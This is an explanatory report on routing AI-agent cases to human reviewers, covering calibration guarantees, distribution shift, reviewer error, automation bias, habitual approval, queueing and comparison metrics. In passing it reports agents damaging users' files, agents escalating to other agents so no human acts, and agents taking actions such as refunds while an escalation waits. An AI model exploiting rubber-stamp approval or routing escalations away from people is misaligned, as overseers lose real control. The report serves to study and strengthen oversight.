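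Much of the excess at strict targets may be a selection effect. The guarantee covers all 210 combinations of dataset and definition, including those where the method sent nothing to the simple model and so couldn't miss the target. At the 10% target, the method used the simple model in only 34 combinations and overshot in 7 of them, which is 3% of the 210 but about 21% of the 34. The 21% is the relevant rate for an operator who has just received a certificate. A pass is more likely to be luck when the confidence score is weak and the target is strict.

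The search is also flawed. It starts at the loosest threshold and accepts the first one that passes. Uddin and colleagues justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure, while their search continues after each one. The search therefore has repeated chances to accept an unsafe threshold.

Uddin and Bauer use the same search and note that violations fell almost steadily as the threshold rose. This trend doesn't solve the problem, because the search still tries all the unsafe thresholds first. They mention the strict-to-loose order as a more rigorous alternative, and an operator should use it.

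Both systems route between models, but the method also works for escalation to people because it needs only a right-or-wrong label for each accepted case. The labels must be defined differently, though. Both papers compare the cheaper model with the stronger one, while a service that escalates to employees should count every wrong automatic result. Its labels will also cost more because a person has to produce or check them.

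Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, applied a similar bound to a system that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation in a case and is designed to escalate cases to lawyers. In a test on 1,000 past cases with an accuracy floor of 95%, the system decided 14% of cases alone and was right on 96.8% of those. It wrongly decided about 0.5% of all cases, for a safe-routing rate of about 99.5%. An untuned version decided 29% of cases alone but got 3.8% of all cases wrong that way. No lawyers took part, so the test measured how well the system routed cases but not how well lawyers would review the escalated ones.

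### A better score lets the agent keep more

Under the same tolerance and test, the confidence score that ranks results better usually lets the agent handle more requests itself. In Cheng and colleagues' router, for example, a classifier first reads the whole message and picks the most likely request, such as "declined payment". The usual confidence score is the gap between the classifier's scores for its top two options.

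Cheng and colleagues added a second classifier that uses only words and short runs of letters. The "signed lexical evidence" is the second classifier's score for the first classifier's choice minus its highest score for any other option. If the message contains the word "fee" but the first classifier chose "declined payment", the evidence will probably be negative. A small statistical model combines both signals into one confidence score and never changes the first classifier's choice.

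This reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by 15.8% on BANKING77, 15.1% on CLINC150 and 11.8% on HWU64, compared with a score from the first classifier alone. All three datasets are collections of short requests to assistants. With a 5% tolerance, the share of requests accepted rose from 87.8% to 89.6% on BANKING77 and from 79.2% to 84.3% on HWU64. On CLINC150, it was already almost 100%.

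Here, the system accepts a request by acting on its guess about what the customer wants. Otherwise, it can ask a follow-up question. The 5% tolerance therefore covers only misunderstood requests. To bound the safe-routing rate, an operator would have to label the final outcomes.

### Cases that go wrong together

The bound assumes that the labeled cases are independent, but they may not be. If a delivery company has an outage, 200 customers may ask the same question on the same day, and the agent will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong.

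Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied this problem in a system that judges whether agents have completed their tasks and leaves uncertain cases to people. Their data contain many attempts at each task. On one dataset with 32 web tasks, the ordinary bound allowed 98% of the judgments to be automated with a 20% error budget. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks, errors exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the samples, although the bound was supposed to limit this to at most 5%. They could not make the ordinary bound fail in simulations, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

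A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. If the 700 automatic resolutions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 127 independent cases, and the bound on selective risk would rise from 6.6% to about 9%.

Gan and colleagues found this correction too conservative because it approved no automation on their data with a 10% error budget. They instead resample whole tasks many times and approve a threshold only if the error rate stays within the budget in nearly all the resamples. This method is approximate, but its guarantee failed in at most 1% of simulated trials. A shop could do the same by resampling customers or incidents instead of single messages.

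### Rare and serious requests

An agent can meet its target for average error while handling a small group of requests badly. Suppose 70 of the 700 automatic resolutions are refunds or cancellations, and the agent gets 14 of them wrong. Its error rate on those requests is 20%, but its overall rate is still 5% if it makes 21 mistakes on the other 630. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) makes the same point about the fields within a single action. When an agent pays an invoice, its average error across all the fields can be within the limit even if it gets the recipient wrong too often. The paper therefore sets a separate error limit for each type of field.

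Each budget, like each threshold, needs its own evidence. If an agent would resolve five cancellations of expensive orders a week on its own, the shop needs more than a year to collect the 299 error-free cases required to promise an error rate of at most 1%. Until then, a fixed rule that escalates every such cancellation is usually better.

In Saka's study, only about 10% of the court cases ended without a violation. Across 200 random splits of the data, accuracy fell below the floor in 1.5% of splits for the common outcome and 46% for the rare one. Saka blames the small number of rare cases, but a small sample alone should just prevent an exact bound from certifying anything. The failures probably also had to do with choosing among thresholds on the same cases and then measuring accuracy on very few test cases.

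### When requests change

All these guarantees assume future requests come from the same source as the labeled ones. Cheng and colleagues' results on CLINC150 show that even a small difference can matter. The classifier was wrong on 3.3% of the calibration requests but 5.1% of the official test requests. The calibrated router accepted nearly every request, and its error rate exceeded the 5% tolerance in eight of ten runs. The runs shared a test set, so the eight failures aren't independent.

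Larger changes caused more errors. Swapping two neighboring letters in one word of each message raised the error rate on CLINC150 to 19.4%, while the router still accepted 98.9% of requests. In another test, 10% of requests were for something the system didn't support, and the error rate reached 14.1%. A shop that launches a new product could see a similar effect.

Some methods keep errors within a target more reliably than others when requests change. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose from a fixed list of options, using a 10% error target. The tests introduced new topics, new request types and changes in the mix of requests. With a score that combined several warning signs, errors exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for a score based only on the probability of the top answer. The researchers had fitted the better score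 partly on two other unfamiliar datasets, so an operator may benefit from including unusual requests in the calibration data. They state that no guarantee is possible for a kind of change that the data don't include.

An operator can detect some changes in the mix of requests without new labels. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of answers in the model's last 50 decisions with the usual mix. This detected 95% to 99% of the changes that monitors based on confidence or text had missed. A shop, for example, could track the share of requests its agent classifies as cancellations.

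Such a monitor would miss many policy changes. If a shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, customers may write the same messages and the agent may give the same answers with the same confidence, but some of those answers are now wrong. Because the shop knows the date of the change, it can escalate all return requests starting that day and let the agent draft answers without sending them. Employees' decisions then provide new labels.

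A model update requires a new test too, because the old bound applies to the old model's scores and results. *RADE* recommends running each new version on a permanent set of stored requests and a fresh set of unfamiliar ones, then measuring the share whose outcome type changed, such as from "escalate" to "answer". If 60 of 1,000 stored requests change, a person can inspect those 60. The operator has to check correctness separately, because a change may be an improvement and the measure misses answers that change from right to wrong.

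### How often to recalibrate

*RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports results from a system that chooses among four models of increasing cost. The system handled about 5,000 live queries a day for eight weeks in a company's customer-service division. A violation is an answer below the required quality that the system accepted instead of escalating to a larger model. With weekly recalibration, the violation rate was 4.8%, against a target of 5%. If that is a share of all queries, as the paper's definition implies, the safe-routing rate was 95.2%.

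The 4.8% is a measured result that the paper's procedure doesn't guarantee. Guo and colleagues set each threshold so that about 95% of good enough answers would pass. This limits needless escalations but not the number of bad answers that pass. In the running example, a threshold that accepts 95% of right results would be even looser than the loose setting, which already lets through 100 mistakes.

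Their own tests also suggest that the margin was thin. With 500 calibration cases per task and model, the violation rate in the benchmark was 4.2% (95% interval 2.5% to 6.6%), and it rose to 8.1% when the subject matter changed. The pilot produced two types of failure that had not appeared in the benchmark (errors in scanned documents and references to earlier messages), and the system handled both by escalating. The pilot sent only part of the traffic through the system and included no randomized comparison.

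Weekly recalibration was enough for that company, but Cheng and colleagues conclude that their results don't support a universal interval. They say an operator should decide in advance what evidence of change will trigger a new calibration.

The interval also depends on how fast labels arrive. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 requests a week, uses the strict setting, and audits a tenth of the 500 automatic resolutions, which gives it 50 labels a week. If the true error rate is 2%, it needs about five weeks of labels to have a three-in-four chance of supporting a promise that the rate is at most 5%. If its products or policies change every month, the oldest labels will be out of date before it has enough. In that case, it can audit more cases, accept a weaker promise, or let the agent resolve fewer types of request on its own.

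The risk of issuing a wrong certificate also grows with the number issued. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in eight independent weeks could be as high as 34%. To keep the risk at 5% over a year of weekly certificates, the shop would need 136 error-free cases each week for a 5% tolerance, instead of 59.

Some newer methods, such as the one in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), use a bound that remains valid however often the operator checks it. In a test on a medical model that kept learning during use, the running error rate never exceeded the target in 20 repetitions at each of three targets (20%, 25% and 30%). However, the 30% target was not a meaningful test, because the model was wrong less than 30% of the time even when it answered everything.

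*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with many labels from another model. In its tests, this method detected drops in performance sooner, and more accurate labeling models gave tighter bounds.

After an alarm, the operator still has to choose a response. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats recalibration and retraining as separate actions and assumes that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. Recalibration is enough only if the model's scores still rank requests correctly. Otherwise, the operator has to retrain the model or escalate the affected requests.

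## Is a case safe once it has been escalated?

The safe-routing rate counts all 300 escalated requests in the running example as safe, but employees make mistakes too. Review success is the probability that a human settles an escalated case correctly. If it is 90%, employees get 270 of the 300 right, and the reliability of the whole system is:

system reliability = auto-resolution rate × automatic accuracy + escalation rate × review success = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.935

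So 665 + 270 = 935 of the 1,000 requests end correctly, or 93.5%, three points below the safe-routing rate of 96.5%. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the same weighted average for any system that either predicts or defers to an expert. The table shows this average for the three thresholds from earlier.

| Setting | Safe-routing rate | System reliability at 95% review success | At 90% | At 85% |
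|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99.0% | 96.5% | 94.0% | 91.5% |
| Middle | 96.5% | 95.0% | 93.5% | 92.0% |
| Loose | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Escalate everything | 100% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% |

Escalating every request gives the best safe-routing rate, but if employees handle 90% of escalated requests correctly, it leads to more wrong outcomes than the strict or middle setting. If they handle 85% correctly, the middle setting leads to fewer wrong outcomes than the strict one. This is because the agent gets 87.5% of the 200 requests that only the strict setting escalates right, slightly more than the employees would.

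The safe-routing rate can be much higher than the share of cases routed correctly. Ericsson's bug router had a safe-routing rate of 92.5%, but if engineers were as accurate as usual (75%) on the reports it left to them, only about 75% of all reports went to the right place first.

### The threshold when reviewers make mistakes

The earlier formula for the cheapest threshold assumed that employees always resolve escalated cases correctly. If a mistake costs the same whoever makes it, the expected costs for a result with confidence p become:

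- escalate: escalation cost + (1 − review success) × error cost
- resolve alone: (1 − p) × error cost

Escalating is cheaper when

p < review success − escalation cost / error cost

If an escalation costs $5 and an error costs $50, the threshold is 0.90 when employees are always right, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule assumes. If employees are right 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.85. At that accuracy, the total cost per 1,000 requests is $4,250 at the strict setting (0.90), $4,000 at the middle setting (0.80) and $3,975 at 0.85.

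The formula should use the chance that an employee settles the case at hand correctly, which may differ from the average. Suppose the agent is 70% sure about an unusual warranty claim, and employees get such claims right 75% of the time. Escalating costs $5 plus an expected $12.50 in mistakes, while letting the agent decide costs an expected $15 in mistakes. The agent should therefore settle the claim itself if it has the authority.

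### Escalated cases are harder than average

An operator can't use employees' overall accuracy to estimate how often they will resolve escalated cases correctly, because the routing layer sends them the harder cases. In the running example, the agent would get 55% of the escalated requests wrong, compared with 5% of those it keeps. Whatever confuses the agent, such as a vague message or a contradictory policy, often confuses people too.

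Review success also changes with the threshold. Suppose employees are right on 98% of the cases the agent would have gotten right and 80% of those it would have gotten wrong. At the strict setting, the agent would have gotten 310 of the 500 escalated cases right, so review success is 91%. It falls to 88% at the middle setting and 86% at the loose one, where the agent would have gotten two thirds of the escalated cases wrong. An operator who loosens the threshold but keeps using the earlier review success figure will overestimate how well employees do on the cases that are still escalated.

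Moving the threshold the other way sends employees more cases, which may tire them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with 125 actions proposed by a coding agent, most of them dangerous or in need of approval. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%.

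| Reviews before fatigue | Escalation rate that lets the least danger through | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve, and no people took part. The simulation shows that a safe-routing rate can rise while fewer dangerous actions get stopped. Experiments are needed to find out whether real reviewers tire this quickly.

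### Reviewers who see the agent's answer

If the routing layer acts after the agent has finished, the employee usually sees the agent's draft. This saves time but can lead to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information.

The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

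| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted it, and those given advice with planted errors did significantly worse than those given error-free advice.

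These studies may overstate the problem for employees doing their normal jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and those of the nine that did the same found a much weaker effect. Expertise doesn't always prevent the bias, though, since the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

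People check more when checking is easy. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that the safety report cites, people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which participants accepted fewer wrong answers when verifying them took less work. Explanations helped only if they made verification easier. For the customer with two orders, a link to both orders would therefore be more useful than a paragraph on why the agent chose one of them.

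Another remedy is to make the employee decide before seeing the draft. Jarmak reports that Buçinca and colleagues tested such interruptions on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance, whereas explanations didn't. Participants liked the most effective versions least, so a company that judges its review screen by employee satisfaction could remove the step that reduces overreliance.

A warning about the specific case may be less intrusive. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A 50% error rate is unrealistic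 for ordinary use of ChatGPT, but it is close to the rate in the running example, where 55% of the drafts for escalated requests are wrong.

### Approving by habit

Employees who rarely see a wrong draft have little reason to look closely. The earlier agent would get only 20 of 1,000 requests wrong. If its routing layer escalates 300 requests, including 18 of those 20, the safe-routing rate is 99.8%. But an employee who approves every draft is right on 94% of the escalated cases, and all 20 mistakes still reach customers, as they would with no routing layer. Review success should therefore also be measured separately for cases where the draft was wrong.

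Low escalation precision makes such habits more likely, and low precision is hard to avoid when errors are rare. Jarmak calculates that a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research showing that people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer.

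The same pattern appeared in the largest recent test with an AI agent, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the agent asked to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than a real developer because they weren't working on their own code. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a command meant to be obviously dangerous.

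Anthropic also found that its users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't show carelessness. But the contrast suggests people engage more with one substantial decision than with dozens of small ones.

The 2026 study *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and its findings fit this explanation. User review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the approval request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

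Reviewers can also get into the habit of approving over a period of weeks. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more over time and the rest approved less. Better code could explain part of the shift, but reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which suggests habit. The paper recommends rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals.

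A recent visible failure can restore reviewers' attention, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

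Participants found half the hidden defects right after a task that visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is so small that the size of the drop is very uncertain. Time was a better sign of a good review than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

Operators can measure these habits in their own service. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends mixing harmless but materially wrong proposals into the queue, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company claims in its policy.

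### When the queue fills up

Escalated cases also have to wait for an employee. Suppose a service receives 30 requests an hour, and its one reviewer can settle 10 escalated cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and vary in length in the way that simple queueing models assume, the long-run average wait is:

average wait = (arrivals / capacity) / (capacity − arrivals)

| Share escalated | Escalated cases per hour | Average wait |
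|---|---|---|
| 15% (loose) | 4.5 | 5 minutes |
| 28% | 8.4 | 32 minutes |
| 30% (middle) | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 32% | 9.6 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 50% (strict) | 15 | Grows without limit |

Near capacity, a small change in the threshold has a large effect on the wait. Escalating 32% of requests instead of 30% adds less than one case an hour but more than doubles the wait. At the strict setting, the backlog grows by five cases an hour. A second reviewer would cut the average wait to about 8 minutes at the strict setting and under 2 minutes at the middle one.

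A correct decision can come too late to help. If the shop ships our customer's unwanted order after 40 minutes, an employee who identifies the right order after 54 minutes can't stop it from shipping. For urgent requests, review success should count only cases that someone settles in time. A long queue may also affect reviewers' decisions. Jarmak cites a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe, though no more frequent.

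The best threshold therefore depends on how many cases are already waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model an LLM that can pass cases to a queue for experts. The total cost is the sum of a fee for each escalation, a cost for each wrong answer from the LLM, and a holding cost per period for every case in the queue. They prove that the policy with the lowest total cost escalates a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the escalation fee plus the cost of the extra waiting that the case will cause.

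In the running example, if an additional case causes $10 worth of waiting for its own customer and those behind it, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 1 − ($5 + $10)/$50 = 0.70. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right. If reviews succeed only 95% of the time, the threshold falls further, to 0.65.

In a test on medical exam questions, using a version that learns the LLM's accuracy during use, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts cleared each case before the next question arrived, but was essential for keeping costs low when they were slower. In customer service, the rule means the agent makes more mistakes at busy times. That may be acceptable for delivery questions, but a shop would want to keep a fixed rule for expensive cancellations and hire enough people to handle them.

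### Escalations that reach nobody

Some escalation queues have no staff. Pan, in *The Human Escalation Path Nobody Staffed*, argues that teams often treat "escalate to human" as finished once the software creates a ticket. An agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day and escalates 5% of them creates 500 tickets. At six minutes each, those tickets take 50 hours a day, which would require more than six full-time employees working without breaks.

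Pan describes several ways such handoffs fail. Tickets go to a shared inbox that nobody is responsible for, or to a team with no agreed response time. In other cases, an unsure employee sends the ticket back to the agent, which escalates it again. These are a practitioner's observations, without figures on how often each happens. Pan also notes that a customer who gives up in the queue may never be counted as handled by a human, so the agent's deflection rate improves. The safe-routing rate also fails to capture these abandoned cases.

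The recipient of an escalation may also be another agent. Pan's *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent* describes an audit of a system that escalated cases by opening tickets in a support queue. Another team had since added a triage agent to that queue. The triage agent passed difficult tickets to a specialist agent, which escalated them to the same queue when it was unsure. No human had touched any of the escalations in the audit's sample, although the software recorded every one as successful.

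Pan proposes measuring the share of escalations in which a person demonstrably did something, such as writing a reply. If no person did, the case should be counted as an automatic resolution. If another agent closes 60 of the 300 escalated requests in the running example and gets 30 wrong, the true auto-resolution rate is 76% instead of 70%, and the safe-routing rate is 93.5% instead of 96.5%.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit on every request for approval. When the limit expires, the system should notify a second reviewer or fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. Blocking works well for a suspicious refund but is a poor default when inaction causes the harm, as when a customer is trying to stop a fraudulent payment.

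### What the employee needs to know

Even a quick handoff can fail if the employee has to start the case again. A handoff should include the evidence and a suggested next step. AWS also advises showing reviewers the possible consequences and highlighting the main points, so that they don't have to search through raw logs. Jarmak adds that an escalation should state who decides, what they can decide, what is on hold and what will restart it.

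*To Ask or Not to Ask* uses an extreme example to show why this information matters. A model has a patient's vital signs, and a doctor has the medical history. Neither can do better than a coin toss alone, so no rule for choosing between them can either, but a model with both would be right every time. Real cases are rarely this extreme, but an employee who sees only the customer's message may likewise lack what the agent found in the account.

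The information can also affect who should get the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) proves that an expert who is a worse choice without advice can become the best choice with it, if the advice improves their decisions enough to cover its cost. For example, a general support employee with a good summary might settle a case that would otherwise need a specialist.

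*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests testing a handoff by measuring how long it takes for someone to acknowledge the case and how long until that person is competently in control of it. It also recommends recording what the agent does in the meantime. If the agent issues a refund while the customer waits, the escalation has failed even if an employee later gives the right answer.

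### How often does a person rescue the task?

Wu and colleagues measured this with HAS-Bench, which also supplied the Safety Rate. It has 397 tasks in retail, telecom, airline service, coding, research and bargaining. Each agent attempted every task alone and then again in "equal partnership" with a person simulated by GPT-4.1. The person could supply missing facts, comment on drafts, and approve or veto actions. The rescue rate is the share of an agent's failures when working alone that became successes with the person's help.

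| Model | Retail | Telecom | Airline | Average of all six domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.8% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.1% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 7.4% | 13.8% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Adding a simulated person left most failures unsolved, even though that person answered at once and never got tired. The agent still had to do most of the work, so these low rates are closer to what happens when an agent asks an employee a short question and then continues. They don't measure how often review succeeds after a complete handover. All five models are well behind those of late 2026, which would probably make better use of the help. Llama's result suggests that a person's input gives a weak agent almost no benefit if the agent can't act on it.

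The rescue rate also doesn't count tasks that go wrong after the person joins. On the 31 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved five alone and three with help. Its rescue rate implies that help gained it two new tasks but that it failed four it had previously solved. Across all models and domains, however, the success rate rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points with help.

Human participation had a clearer effect on unauthorized actions, raising the Safety Rate by an average of 26.9 points on the 35 tasks with protected actions. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the rate was 100% when the person could only approve or veto actions, 51% when they could only answer questions, and 54% when they could only comment on drafts. An operator who wants to prevent unauthorized refunds therefore needs an approval step and can't rely on the agent asking good questions. However, the Safety Rate measures only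 whether the agent obtained approval, so an agent would score just as well with a reviewer who approves everything.

Different kinds of help worked best for other problems. Answering the agent's questions rescued 48% of failed tasks when it lacked a fact, and commenting on drafts rescued 31% when the work needed repeated checking. For five of the six types of problem, one kind of help did better than all three together, though some differences were small.

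More human involvement could also cause failures. Wu and colleagues tested a setting on coding and research tasks in which the person gave information at a fixed point without being asked. GPT-4.1 solved 27 tasks that it had failed in equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had solved there. In those 13, the person had spoken too early or given redundant or distracting information.

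## Which measures capture safety and automation together?

Escalating more cases raises the safe-routing rate but lowers the auto-resolution rate, so an operator comparing two agents has to combine the two figures. The four common ways are to compare auto-resolution at a fixed safe-routing rate, average the error rate over the whole risk-coverage curve, assign penalties to escalations and mistakes, or set hard limits on severe failures and optimize within them. These methods can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

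### Two agents whose order flips

Suppose Agent A is the agent from the running example and Agent B is a competitor. Each would get 800 of the same 1,000 requests right. B's confidence score is better at catching ordinary mistakes, but 8 of B's 100 most confident results are wrong. The table shows how many mistakes each agent lets through, with the number of serious ones, such as wrongly canceled expensive orders, in parentheses.

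| Auto-resolution rate | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 (0) | 10 (4) |
| 50% | 10 (1) | 16 (5) |
| 70% | 35 (5) | 24 (6) |
| 85% | 100 (12) | 65 (9) |

An escalation costs $5, a mistake costs $50, and we assume for now that employees settle every escalated case correctly. If the operator must either use a setting in the table or escalate every case, the agents compare as follows.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
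|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-resolution with a safe-routing rate of at least 99% | 50% | 30% | A |
| Auto-resolution with a safe-routing rate of at least 97.5% | 50% | 70% | B |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 4.8% | 6.0% | A |
| Average generalized risk (lower is better) | 4.0% | 3.5% | B |
| Lowest cost per request | $3.00 | $2.70 | B |
| Lowest cost per request with at most 2 serious mistakes | $3.00 | $5.00 | A |

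B breaks the limit in the last row at every setting, so it has to escalate everything.

### Auto-resolution at a fixed safe-routing rate

Fixing a safety floor and comparing how much work each agent takes over is the easiest approach to explain, and the result describes a setting the operator could use. But the ranking can depend on the floor, so a vendor who has seen both curves could argue for whichever floor, 99% or 97.5%, favors its own agent.

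The safe-routing rate counts mistakes as a share of all requests, so an agent that resolves only 5% of requests can get one in five of those wrong and still meet a 99% floor. A vendor could also add 1,000 requests that the agent always escalates to a 1,000-request test, which would let the agent make twice as many mistakes and still meet the floor. If the vendor then reported auto-resolution only for "eligible" requests, both rates would look good.

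Capping selective risk, the error rate among the requests the agent keeps, prevents this. Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, report the highest coverage possible under such a cap. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, choose a system's settings the same way. In their system, one model writes an answer and another scores it, and the first can revise the answer until it passes or no rounds remain. Lowering the passing score or allowing more rounds never reduces the share of tasks automated, but the error rate can rise or fall.

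Human experts label a sample of the answers that pass. The method then picks the setting with the highest estimated automation from those that pass a statistical test. With errors capped at 5%, the share of financial-report questions automated rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as experts labeled more answers. The models didn't change, and the error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%.

A low auto-resolution rate at a fixed level of safety can mean that the agent is weak or that nobody has checked enough of its work. Two vendors' rates are comparable only if they are based on similar numbers of labels. Cho and Sun prove that halving the gap between an agent's error rate and the cap on that rate roughly quadruples the number of labels needed.

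### The whole curve in one number

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all auto-resolution rates, so it doesn't require choosing a floor. A has the better AURC because B's worst mistakes are among its most confident results. A service that plans to automate 70% of its requests would never operate below 30% auto-resolution, but that part of the curve adds about 1.8 percentage points to B's AURC and 0.2 to A's.

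Averaging generalized risk, the share of all requests that the agent both keeps and gets wrong, reverses the order. Traub and colleagues show that this average depends on only two numbers:

average generalized risk = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − accuracy)² / 2

A and B have the same accuracy, so their order depends only on AUROC, the chance that a right result has higher confidence than a wrong one. AUROC is about 0.88 for A and 0.90 for B.

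Which average is better depends on the purpose. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) prefers a version of AURC because generalized risk gives less weight to errors at low coverage, which are the paper's main focus. In its data, methods ranked similarly under both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

AURC is also easy to distort when many results have the same confidence. Suppose an agent gives all 1,000 requests a confidence of 0.80 and gets 200 wrong. The score is useless for routing, and the AURC should be 20%. But if the test file happens to list the right results first and the software keeps that order, the AURC comes out at 2.1%, the same as for a perfect ranking. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids this by averaging over every possible order within a tied group. If t results with a errors come before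 a group of g results with b errors, the expected selective risk after the first j results in the group is

(a + j × b/g) / (t + j)

A buyer should ask how a vendor handled ties, especially if its agent states only a few different confidence values.

### Expected cost per request

Putting a price on mistakes and escalations makes the trade-off explicit. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score that amounts to the same thing:

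utility = auto-resolution rate × (1 − selective risk − τ)

Here τ is the confidence at which acting and escalating are equally good, which is 0.90 in the running example. The strict setting scores 0.040, the middle one 0.035 and the loose one −0.015. Multiplying these scores by the $50 cost of a mistake gives savings per request of $2.00, $1.75 and −$0.75 compared with escalating everything. A negative score means the company would be better off without the agent at that setting.

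The prices are the weak point. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates that having a person handle a customer-service task costs $2.06, based on six minutes at $20.59 an hour. That leaves out overheads and the customer's wait, so the running example's $5 is plausible. The cost of a mistake is much harder to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, sets the cost of a human review at about 0.64 times the cost of an undetected error. By the earlier formula, the model's decision should stand whenever it is more than 36% likely to be right. The paper reports that other ratios didn't change its ranking of methods, but they would change how many posts a person sees.

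The prices assigned to mistakes can also change the ranking. If a serious mistake costs more than $110 and other mistakes still cost $50, A becomes cheaper than B, so B's vendor has a reason to argue for pricing serious mistakes at $100.

An average cost can also hide rare, expensive mistakes. A $10,000 mistake that happens once in 10,000 requests adds only $1 to the average cost per request. And if the company counts only its own losses, the average leaves out the afternoon a customer spends undoing a wrong cancellation.

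### Limits on failures that have no price

*RADE*, short for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, uses prices where they make sense and limits elsewhere. Its objective is a net value per request:

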